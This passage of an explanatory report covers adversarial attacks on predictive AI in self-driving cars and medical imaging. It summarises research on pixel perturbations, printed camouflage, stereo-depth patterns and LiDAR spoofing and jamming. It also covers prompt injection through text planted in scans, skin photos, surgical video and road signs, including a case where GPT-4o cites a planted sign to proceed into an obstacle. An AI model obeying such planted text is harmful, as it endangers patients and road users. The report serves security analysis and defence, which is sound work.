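# Security of Predictive AI in Self-Driving Perception and Diagnostic Imaging

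## What is predictive AI, and what do a self-driving car and a diagnostic scanner use it for?

A predictive AI model answers a set question about its input, such as a photograph, a scan or a stream of sensor readings, by returning a label, a location, a number or a forecast. Generative AI instead produces new text or images. Self-driving cars use predictive models to find obstacles and forecast what other road users will do, and hospitals use them to mark signs of disease on scans. A mistake in either setting can injure someone. An attacker can make many of these models give a wrong answer by altering the input, sometimes by less than a person can notice. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them.

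Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that NIST, the US standards agency, published in March 2025. It divides AI systems into predictive ones (PredAI) and generative ones (GenAI). Its glossary has no entry for predictive AI, so the definition here is based on its description of how these systems work. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Training is usually supervised, which means the examples come with the right answers. During deployment, the trained model makes predictions about new data that has no answers attached. The task is called classification if the output comes from a fixed list, and regression if it is a continuous number. A model that labels a road sign "stop" or "speed limit" is a classifier, and so is one that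 labels a chest X-ray "nodule" or "no nodule".

The line between predictive and generative AI has blurred. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the word "generative" for the model that proposes the car's path. Palmer's *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (2026) describes two devices that draft whole chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. It is more useful to classify these systems by their output than by their label. The path planner is predictive because a path is a set of positions, but the report-drafting devices are generative because they write new text.

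### One camera frame in a car

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes the usual steps between a car's camera filming a pedestrian who steps off the kerb and the car braking.

The camera frame starts as a grid of pixel values. Perception, the stage that turns sensor data into objects, runs it through a neural network that outputs a list of detections. Each detection has a box, a class and a confidence score, such as a box labeled "pedestrian" with a score of 0.93. LiDAR, which times reflected laser pulses, supplies a cloud of 3D points, and radar supplies distance and speed. Sensor fusion combines information from all three sensors. In early fusion, the system merges the raw or lightly processed data before it looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system matches their detections, for example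 when the LiDAR box overlaps the camera box by more than a set threshold. Tracking then links the pedestrian to detections of the same person in earlier frames to determine which way the person is moving.

Trajectory prediction forecasts where a pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Khan and colleagues treat this as part of planning. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed, using maps and an estimate of the car's position, and control turns that choice into steering and braking commands. Each stage relies on the one before it, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the forecast and the plan omit that pedestrian too.

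Self-driving cars now use trained models at nearly every step before control. At Waymo, one network fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, a slower vision-language model adds hints about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder predicts other road users' behaviour and generates paths. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people exaggerate the contrast between the two companies.

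Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate, AI-based validation layer that can overrule these models by checking every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer independent, but in the company's 2025 description, the decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them, which suggests that the two share some inputs. A checker that used the same list of objects as the decoder would approve a path through a pedestrian missing from that list. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks. Waymo is criticizing its competitors here, but its argument for checking a model from outside is reasonable.

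People can intervene too, to a degree that depends on the car. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" needs constant supervision by the driver, despite its name. A driverless car has only remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them are on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles. They answer requests from the car's software, which may reject their advice. The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 from abroad; a car at 50 km/h covers about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay is probably a smaller problem than relying on the software to request help. If the software starts every exchange, the car won't send a request when it has confidently missed a pedestrian.

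*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that none would disclose how often remote staff step in. Tesla's remote staff can drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information.

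### One chest X-ray in a hospital

Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,039 AI tools for imaging, nearly 80% of the medical AI devices on its list.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how a diagnostic model was used in a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five hospital trusts in England. After a radiographer took an X-ray, software replaced the patient's identity with a code and sent the image to the model in the cloud, which checked it for 29 kinds of abnormality. The model's labels and marks were sent to the PACS, the system that stores and transmits the hospital's images. On randomly chosen days, the software also flagged suspicious cases on the worklist, the queue from which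 staff take their next image to read. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer then read the X-ray with the model's marks available and wrote the report. Clinicians decided on further scans and treatment.

The trained model is one step in this process, and it influences the marks on the image and the order of the queue. Staff often overrule the marks. The model and the human report disagreed on 30.3% of the X-rays, and experts who reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements found nothing to act on in 21,511. But overruling the model can delay a diagnosis. In 53 of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the model had marked something and the human report was normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients where both had found an abnormality.

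Flagging cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it, and the time to a cancer diagnosis did not change significantly. Flagging matters more in emergencies. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a deployment in which AI cut the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull from 512 minutes to 19. An attacker who could only suppress the flag would therefore have little effect on a lung patient in England, but might delay detection of a brain bleed by several hours.

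It is unclear how reliably radiologists catch a model's mistakes. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays using a tool that sorts images by urgency and drafts the report from the model's findings. The radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added a finding the model had not flagged in 3.1%. The low rate of additions could mean that the model rarely misses anything, or that people look less carefully where it has marked nothing. The study measured speed, not accuracy, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The median time per report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for images in the "normal" class, which leaves little time to notice something the model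 has missed.

Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that the company Vara obtained a European certification in September 2026 to report normal breast-screening exams without direct review by a radiologist. If this trade-press account is right, a tumour hidden from the model could go unnoticed because no radiologist would directly review the exam.

### The adversarial example

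An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Write the original image as x, a long list of pixel values, and the alteration as δ. The attacker feeds the model x + δ and looks for the δ that raises the model's loss the most, under the condition that no pixel changes by more than a limit ε:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

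Here y is the correct answer and L is the loss. The limit keeps the altered image close enough to the original that a person would still give the right answer. Researchers also use other limits, such as a cap on the number of pixels changed.

It is not obvious that a tiny ε should be enough. A simple model shows why it can be. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, and a positive total means "disease". The attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each change pushes the total the same way, so the whole shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Take an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 1/255, which is a single step on the brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. The score then moves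 by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the model converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, raising a score by 5.9 can raise the predicted probability of disease from 5% to 95%.

If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the effects cancel out. With every weight at size 0.01, the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than when the changes are coordinated. Each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases, so the harm comes from coordinating the directions.

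The arithmetic above is an illustration, not a measurement of any product, and real networks are not linear. But close to a given image, a network's loss often behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and an attacker who has the model can calculate the weights in that sum (the gradient). The simplest attacks use the gradient to change the image in one step, and stronger ones take many steps. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently showed how to find adversarial examples by optimisation, in linear models and in neural networks.

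The limit ε suits attacks on digital files. But a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, and it has to keep working as distance, angle and light vary.

### What attackers want, control and know

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims by which property of the system they violate. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the output the attacker wants, such as an empty road or a clean scan. An attack on availability keeps users from getting timely answers, for instance by giving the model inputs that slow it down. In a moving car, a late detection can be as bad as none. An attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its training data, which in a hospital means patients' records.

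The taxonomy also lists six capabilities.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change training examples | Poisoning (corrupting the model in training) |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Poisoning |
| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm or a library it uses | Poisoning |
| Testing data control | Alter the inputs of a deployed model | Evasion (adversarial examples) |
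| Query access | Send inputs and read the outputs | Black-box evasion, privacy attacks |
| Label limit | Change training examples but not their labels | Poisoning with correct-looking labels |

Label limit is really a restriction, and "testing data" is a confusing name for whatever a model receives in use. Cars and hospitals differ most in the testing data row. A car's inputs come from the street, so anyone who can stand at the roadside controls a little of them. To alter a scan, an attacker generally needs access to the systems of the hospital or a supplier.

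Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries; recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and might know a model's architecture but not its parameters. Someone who cannot query the target at all can still try a transfer attack, which means building a substitute model, designing the attack on that, and hoping it also works on the target.

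### Safety and security

Safety engineering mostly deals with accidental faults, such as a dirty lens, a failed sensor or an unusual patient. Engineers estimate how often each fault occurs and add enough redundancy to make the combined risk acceptable. Security engineers assume an opponent who looks for the worst case and then causes it. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy therefore excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy.

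The two approaches can disagree about the same design. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million times, which satisfies the safety engineer. But an attacker who builds an object that defeats both sensors makes the misses dependent, so that estimate no longer holds. Khan and colleagues also argue that the logic that reconciles conflicting sensors is a target.

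Waymo reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, and it earlier reported a serious-injury crash rate less than a tenth that of human drivers. This record is strong evidence of safety in ordinary traffic but much weaker evidence of safety under attack, because nobody knows how many of those miles involved an attempted attack.

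## How do attacks on predictive models differ from attacks on generative systems?

Vassilev and colleagues index attacks on predictive and generative AI separately. Only five classes of attack appear in both indexes.

| Where the class appears | Attack classes |
|---|---|
| Predictive AI only | Evasion, black-box evasion, energy-latency, model extraction, data reconstruction, property inference, clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoor |
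| Generative AI only | Direct and indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs, prompt extraction, data extraction, training data attacks, leaks from user interactions, compromise of connected resources |
| Both | Data poisoning, model poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, membership inference |

Four of the five shared classes are types of poisoning, which can affect both kinds of model because both learn from data that someone could tamper with. The fifth is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data.

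The predictive entries include energy-latency attacks, which slow the model down or waste its power, and model extraction. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to learn the model's design or build a working copy, often to prepare for a white-box attack. The main generative entry is prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions. The generative index adds a fourth aim, misuse, to integrity, availability and privacy. Misuse means getting around the owner's limits on a model's outputs, for example to obtain instructions for a weapon. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak.

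The two lists overlap more than the table suggests. The body of the same publication describes researchers extracting some of the parameters of commercial language models. It also describes injected prompts that give a model a time-consuming task before it answers, which is effectively an energy-latency attack. Some jailbreaks use the same kind of gradient search as evasion attacks. Misuse is the clearest difference, because a classifier that can only output "nodule" or "no nodule" can't be made to reveal dangerous knowledge.

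### What lies behind the two lists

A biopsy can settle whether a diagnostic model was right, so researchers can measure an attack by counting the correct answers that it turns into wrong ones. They can't score jailbreaks of generative models this way, because instructions for making a weapon can be accurate and still harmful. They need a judge, usually a person or another model, to decide whether an answer was harmful, and the success rate depends partly on how strict the judge is. Some predictive outputs are also hard to score. A car may have several acceptable paths around a parked lorry, so researchers need measures such as collisions to evaluate attacks on planners.

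Attackers also send different inputs to the two kinds of system. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents through one channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which a database runs commands typed into a data field. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* similarly defines prompt injection as input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data. Training fixes an ordinary road-sign classifier's task, so an attacker has no instructions to override and has to alter the signal instead.

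Altering an image is mathematically easier than altering text because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, while a word can only be replaced with another word. Trying every phrase is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10²⁰ five-word sequences. Attackers can now use a language model to propose promising phrases, which removes much of this difficulty.

The attacker's relationship to the product matters more for cars and hospitals. Someone who jailbreaks a generative system is usually its user, so the operator can log the account's activity, limit its queries or ban it. Drivers and radiologists have little reason to sabotage their own tools. The more likely attacker is a third party with no account to ban, and the user is one of the victims. The same is true of indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that a generative model will later read.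 Research on it is therefore more relevant to these two sectors than the better-known research on jailbreaks.

Finally, how soon a model's output is acted on depends more on the product than on whether the model is predictive or generative. People usually read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, whereas a car turns its model's output into steering and braking within a fraction of a second. But a predictive label on a chest X-ray can wait hours for a radiologist, and a generative model can control a robot. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes such a robot's model reason for too long, a delay that would only annoy a chatbot's user but may cause a moving robot to hit something.

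### Planted text in medical images

Vision-language models are generative models that take images and text as input and answer in text. When a doctor asks one whether a scan shows a tumour, the task is predictive. The model's answer can then be right or wrong, as a classifier's can, but the model also follows written instructions.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks on four vision language models. The team used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and skin photographs. They planted an instruction to name the organ and say that it looked healthy, either in the typed prompt, in the image, or in another image sent just before. A physician checked whether each answer reported the lesion.

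| Model | Lesions missed without an attack | Lesions missed with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column shows that the models performed poorly even without an attack, although the team had chosen lesions that looked highly suspicious. No hospital should have relied on these models, whether or not anyone attacked them. Every image showed a cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms.

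Making the injected text hard for people to see sometimes hid it from the model too. Dark grey letters on black worked about as well as plain ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate was 69% with plain letters but 14% with dark grey ones, which is lower than with no attack, so the model probably couldn't read them. Neither adding a reminder to behave ethically nor having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the reminder cut successful injections on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

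To do this, an attacker needs access to the image or the prompt before the model processes it. Clusmann and colleagues suggest a disc from an outside imaging centre or a malicious browser extension as possible routes.

Those models date from 2024. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, used the same mix of 18 cancer cases to test MedGemma, a medical model, and three newer general ones. They also tried transfer attacks with small pixel changes. Their conference abstract, published in December 2025, gives these success rates:

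| Model | Prompt injection | Transferred pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

Claude 4.1 Opus did worst against planted text and second best against pixel changes, so a hospital that tested only one kind of attack could easily pick the wrong model. Pixel changes designed with full access to MedGemma succeeded more than 80% of the time, and publishing a model's parameters gives attackers that access. Medical training may have made MedGemma more resistant to planted text, as the abstract suggests, but one medical model and 18 cases are weak evidence for this. A model can also resist planted text because it is bad at following instructions.

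Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026. They took 52 close-up images of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles, and added a single word, "benign" or "malign", that always contradicted the biopsy. Accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 1.9%. The word was just as effective in the file's metadata, where nobody looking at the picture would see it. The models barely changed their stated confidence, and on repeated runs they gave the same wrong answer in at least 98% of cases.

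These figures are an upper bound, as the paper acknowledges, because the attacker knew every diagnosis. Even without the attack, the models did only slightly better than chance, so they extracted little from the images that could offset the word's influence. The word works more like a false label than an instruction, and it is reasonable for a model to give weight to labels on medical images. Training models to ignore commands inside images might therefore do nothing to stop this attack.

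Planted text can also cause false alarms. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 clips of surgical video. On clips with no bleeding, adding text that falsely reported a bleed cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Text shown for longer had a larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy across all eight tasks fell from 80% to a little over 70% when the text appeared briefly at the start or end of a clip, and to 50% when it stayed on screen throughout.

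The team also asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. These descriptions also went wrong under attack, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the text distorts perception rather than only overriding the final answer. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what it computed, so this evidence is at most suggestive.

### A street sign as a command

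Text in an image can mislead a model that takes no instructions. CLIP is a widely used network that scores how well an image matches each label on a list. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an early experiment in which researchers stuck a handwritten label on an object and CLIP classified the object as whatever the label named. It also cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by an average of 26% under this kind of attack.

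*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used signs with written commands to attack embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. The name is short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". One target was DriveLM, a research system in which a vision-language model receives the views from six car cameras and answers questions about the scene, then about what the car should do. The attacker can put a printed sign in view but cannot touch the car or its software. The attacker can also query the same model beforehand and knows the prompt that the car will give it. This assumes a lot of knowledge about a commercial product, although prompts do leak.

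The pixel attacker described earlier looks for a small change δ that raises the model's loss. The CHAI attacker looks for a sign π, which stands for both its words and its appearance, that works on as many images as possible:

maximise Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = tᵢ ]

Here f is the model, p is its prompt, g(Iᵢ, π) is the i-th image with the sign added, and tᵢ is the output the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model's output matches tᵢ and 0 otherwise. The formula has no limit ε because the sign can be legible. It uses no gradient because the attacker sees only the model's outputs. A second language model proposes phrases and learns from the ones that fail, and a search procedure chooses among the candidates and adjusts their colours.

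On images that the search had not used, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen action 82% of the time with the sign and 2% without it. The open model InternVL did so 51% of the time with the sign and 33% without it, so much of what looks like hijacking in InternVL is poor driving that also occurs without the sign.

The wording of a sign generally mattered more than its appearance. With GPT-4o in DriveLM, attacks succeeded 58% of the time with optimised colours and a randomly chosen candidate phrase, 66% with the candidate phrases in plain colours, and 84% when wording and colours were optimised together. But in a drone-landing task, choosing the colours well raised success from 26% to 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand a sign's instructions to the car.

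The team then printed signs and tested them on a small robotic vehicle facing an obstacle. GPT-4o commanded the vehicle to proceed in 88% of cases with a sign on the obstacle and 4% without one. In its explanation, the model wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. In the surgical videos, by contrast, the models also described the scene incorrectly.

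This difference affects which safeguards work. A separate check of the planned path can catch a bad decision, but not if the text has also removed the obstacle from the list the check uses.

These results do not show that a sign can hijack a car on sale today, because Burbano and colleagues tested older general-purpose models, a research system and a small robot. At Waymo, for example, a sign that fooled the vision-language model would still have to get past the LiDAR, the radar and the validation layer. But carmakers can't solve the problem by making their models ignore text, because cars have to read road signs and obey road workers holding up handwritten boards. An attacker holding up a board would look much the same as a road worker. The problem is easier for hospitals, because no scan needs to contain instructions.

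### Products that contain both kinds of model

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, sorts attacks by what the machine can do instead of by the type of model. Attackers can target the perception of a camera that only recognises faces. If the system also understands language, they can target its reasoning, and if it plans, they can target its choice of route. This approach describes a modern car better than a single label of "predictive" or "generative".

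The predictive/generative division still helps testers choose attacks for individual components. They can try pixel changes and physical objects on the obstacle detector, and add planted text for the vision-language model. However, whether a model can read is a better guide to the tests it needs than whether it generates text, because CLIP can do a purely predictive job and still be misled by a written label.

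Testing each component separately is not enough. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that judges whether a photographed skin lesion is cancerous. One component finds the five most similar reference images and takes their majority diagnosis. The other, a vision-language model, gives its own answer based on the photograph and the retrieved cases. In principle, a disagreement between the two would warn the doctor that something is wrong.

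The team planted text that contradicted the diagnosis in 344 test photographs. Both parts gave the same wrong answer in 55% of cases when the agent cropped each photograph to the lesion before searching for similar images, and in 35% when it searched with the whole photograph. The rate was lower for whole photographs because shrinking them to the size that the search tool accepts can make the text too small for the tool to read. In one example, the letters were 2.6 pixels high in the shrunken whole photograph, compared with 9.1 after cropping.

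With only two possible diagnoses, two wrong answers always match. The share of faulty cases that a comparison can catch is therefore

(cases where only one part is wrong) ÷ (cases where at least one part is wrong)

This came to 29% with cropping first and 57% without. The figures are averages over two small open models, so a stronger agent might do better. But both arrangements used the same models and planted text and differed only in the order of two image-processing steps, so a tester who examined the two models separately could not have predicted which arrangement was safer.

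## How can an attacker change what a car perceives?

Most of the models in a car's perception stage can't read, so planted text doesn't work on them. An attacker has to change the light, laser pulses or radio waves that reach the sensors instead. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 studies dated 2019 to 2025, of which 17 target cameras, 17 LiDAR, 7 radar, and 7 systems that fuse several sensors. In 41 of the 48, the attacker acts on the sensor input.

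Only 15 of the studies include any real-world testing, and the review doesn't count how many of those used a real vehicle, so at most 15 did. The other studies rely on simulators or recorded driving data. Producing a false signal is often the hard part of an attack, but common simulators don't realistically model how a laser beam spreads or how a sensor saturates. A success in one of these simulators therefore mostly shows what would happen if the attacker could produce the signal.

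### Printed patterns

The best-known attack on a car's camera dates from 2018, when Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. They tested a classifier they had trained themselves, not a carmaker's. It classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign in the laboratory and in most frames of a video filmed from a moving car.

Distance alone makes such a sticker hard to design. Take a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels. A sign 0.75 metres wide covers about 52 pixels at a distance of 10 metres and 13 pixels at 40 metres, so fine detail that fools the model up close is missing from the picture farther away. Shadows, low sun and the limits of printer ink change the colours too. Researchers therefore look for a pattern δ that raises the model's average loss over many views:

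maximise (1/N) Σₖ L(tₖ(x, δ), y)

Here x is the object, y is the correct answer, and each tₖ is one random combination of distance, angle and lighting. Averaging removes details that help the attacker in only one view. But a pattern that does well on average may still fail at the angle from which a car actually approaches.

In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the whole body of a car. They attacked models that merge the views of several cameras into one bird's-eye map before detecting objects. A small patch works badly against such models because it covers only part of the vehicle and is out of sight from many angles. An earlier patch attack lowered the detection score of BEVFormer, an open model of this type, from 0.618 to 0.601, where 1 is perfect, while the full-body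 camouflage lowered it to 0.191.

Much of the improvement came from changing the optimiser's objective. When the team optimised the paint directly against the model's detections, the score fell only to 0.564. They did better by simulating each scene twice, with and without the car, and searching for paint that made the two bird's-eye maps as similar as possible around the car's position. Comparing the whole maps had almost no effect, because the car occupies about 3% of the map and noise from the rest obscured the useful signal.

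The team then printed the camouflage, stuck it on a full-size Audi, and photographed the car from various angles and distances. The table shows the share of detections lost compared with the same car in normal paint.

| Model | Best earlier camouflage | New camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used to design the pattern) | 30% | 50% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29% | 47% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 43% | 64% |
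| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35% | 42% |

The average for the three models that the attacker had not used is 51%, so the pattern transfers reasonably well. But these figures probably overstate how well the pattern hid the car. A detection counted only if the predicted box overlapped the true one closely enough, so a slightly misplaced box counted as a success for the attacker, even though a driving system might still brake for it. A driving system also checks for cars many times a second. If it had an independent 50% chance of missing the car in each frame, it would miss the car in five consecutive frames only 3% of the time. A system that misses the car from one angle will probably miss it from similar angles too, which would raise that figure, but separate photographs can't show by how much.

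An attacker can also shine light at the camera instead of printing anything. Visible light may give the attacker away. Infrared light doesn't, but it takes much more power because filters in car cameras block most of it. Khan and colleagues point out that too much power saturates the sensor and can make the model less confident in the fake object. High-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras merge short and long exposures into one picture, so in principle an attacker could also exploit them with a rapidly pulsing light, which can be bright in one exposure and absent from another. LED traffic lights flicker in dashcam videos for a similar reason.

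### Stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. It estimates distance from disparity, which is how far an object shifts between the left and right pictures:

Z = fB/d

Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses, and d is the disparity in pixels. With f = 700 pixels and B = 0.12 metres, a disparity of 8.4 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. An attacker who halves the disparity to 4.2 pixels makes the object appear 20 metres away. Errors grow quickly with distance. Reading the disparity one pixel too low adds 1.4 metres to the estimated distance of an object 10 metres away, but 36 metres to that of an object 40 metres away.

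To find the disparity, the software takes a small area of the left picture and searches along the same row of the right picture for the best match. Repeated patterns make this ambiguous. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the problem as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the cost of matching pixel x at disparity d, s is the width of one repeat, and n is any whole number. If stripes repeat every 4.2 pixels, the object at 10 metres matches about equally well at disparities of 4.2, 8.4 and 12.6 pixels, which correspond to 20, 10 and 6.7 metres.

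Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can control which of these wrong answers the system produces. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate the two pictures, and exploited it with simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Deep-learning models that estimate depth had a similar weakness.

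The team also tested the attack in a driving setting by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem closer than it was (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). Half a second of this could trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack was feasible at speeds of up to 40 km/h. Unnecessary braking is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. Making a vehicle seem 20 metres farther away could be worse, since the car might brake too late, but the braking test doesn't show whether that would happen.

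Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says the same error can occur without an attacker, for example with the stripes on a fence. Carmakers therefore have a reason to fix it even if they think attacks are unlikely.

The earlier paper *DepthVanish* found that a printed patch with a plainly repeated pattern barely affected the software's distance estimate, which was 7.1 metres when the patch was 7 metres away. The attack became much stronger when the researchers added regular gaps between the repeats. This may be because the spacing has to suit the camera's sampling, which happens only by chance with a plain repeat. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that patches optimised pixel by pixel against one stereo model transferred poorly to others. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' patterns exploit a property that many stereo systems share, which would explain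 why they work more widely.

An attacker can also make a car perceive an obstacle that isn't there. In 2022, Zhou, Yan and colleagues projected light from two sources at ZED and Intel RealSense stereo cameras, which then computed a distance to a nonexistent object.

### Fake and missing LiDAR points

LiDAR fires a laser pulse, waits time t for the echo and calculates

distance = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the pulse travels out and back. Delaying an echo by 67 nanoseconds adds 10 metres. An attacker who fires a laser at the sensor can therefore add points where there is nothing (an appearing attack) or displace the points that belong to a real object (a hiding attack).

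The first LiDAR spoofing experiment, in 2015, relayed the sensor's own pulses back to it, according to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Relaying a pulse can only add delay, so the fake object always appeared behind the attacker's device, which was itself the nearer obstacle. In 2017, researchers got around this limit by predicting when the LiDAR would fire and timing their own pulses to match, which produced about 10 fake points. Later teams produced 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020.

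The 2019 study Adv-LiDAR made spoofing a machine-learning problem by optimising the arrangement of fake points so that a trained object detector would accept them as an object. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) recounts that the detector made spoofing difficult, and that the researchers reported a 75% success rate with their method. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), the attack put a fake obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of a vehicle in Baidu's Apollo driving software. The attack assumed full knowledge of the detector, but *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) relaxed this assumption in its black-box version.

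Nearly all of this research used one LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16. Earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could draw any chosen shape in the point cloud, but Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs and found this feasible only on the VLP-16. However, better equipment let them inject more than 6,000 points. With that many, the attacker no longer needs to exploit a flaw in the detector, because the points have the shape of a car and the detector reports one. Training the detector to resist adversarial examples would do little against this attack.

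Many newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses, which prevents an attacker from synchronising with them. An attacker can still hide an object without synchronising, by flooding the sensor with pulses so that nearly every measurement picks up a false return and the real object is lost in the noise. Sato and colleagues used this method to remove more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to hide five cars. Flooding requires no knowledge of the sensor's scanning pattern, so Khan and colleagues generalise too broadly when they say that LiDAR attacks depend on white-box knowledge.

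LiDAR jamming is less serious if the car can recover from it. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) says that jamming is usually easy to detect and stops working when the interference stops. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the jammed point cloud as nearly random noise, with no structure left for recovering the scene. Even if the car detects the jamming, it therefore has no usable LiDAR data in that direction until the interference stops.

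Some sensors also use pulse fingerprinting, which checks that an echo matches the pulses the sensor sent. Manufacturers added it to stop LiDARs on nearby cars from interfering with each other, so the fingerprints are fairly simple, and an attacker who sends enough pulses will match one by chance. A more complex fingerprint would need more laser power, but eye safety limits how much a sensor can use.

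### LiDAR attacks at driving speed

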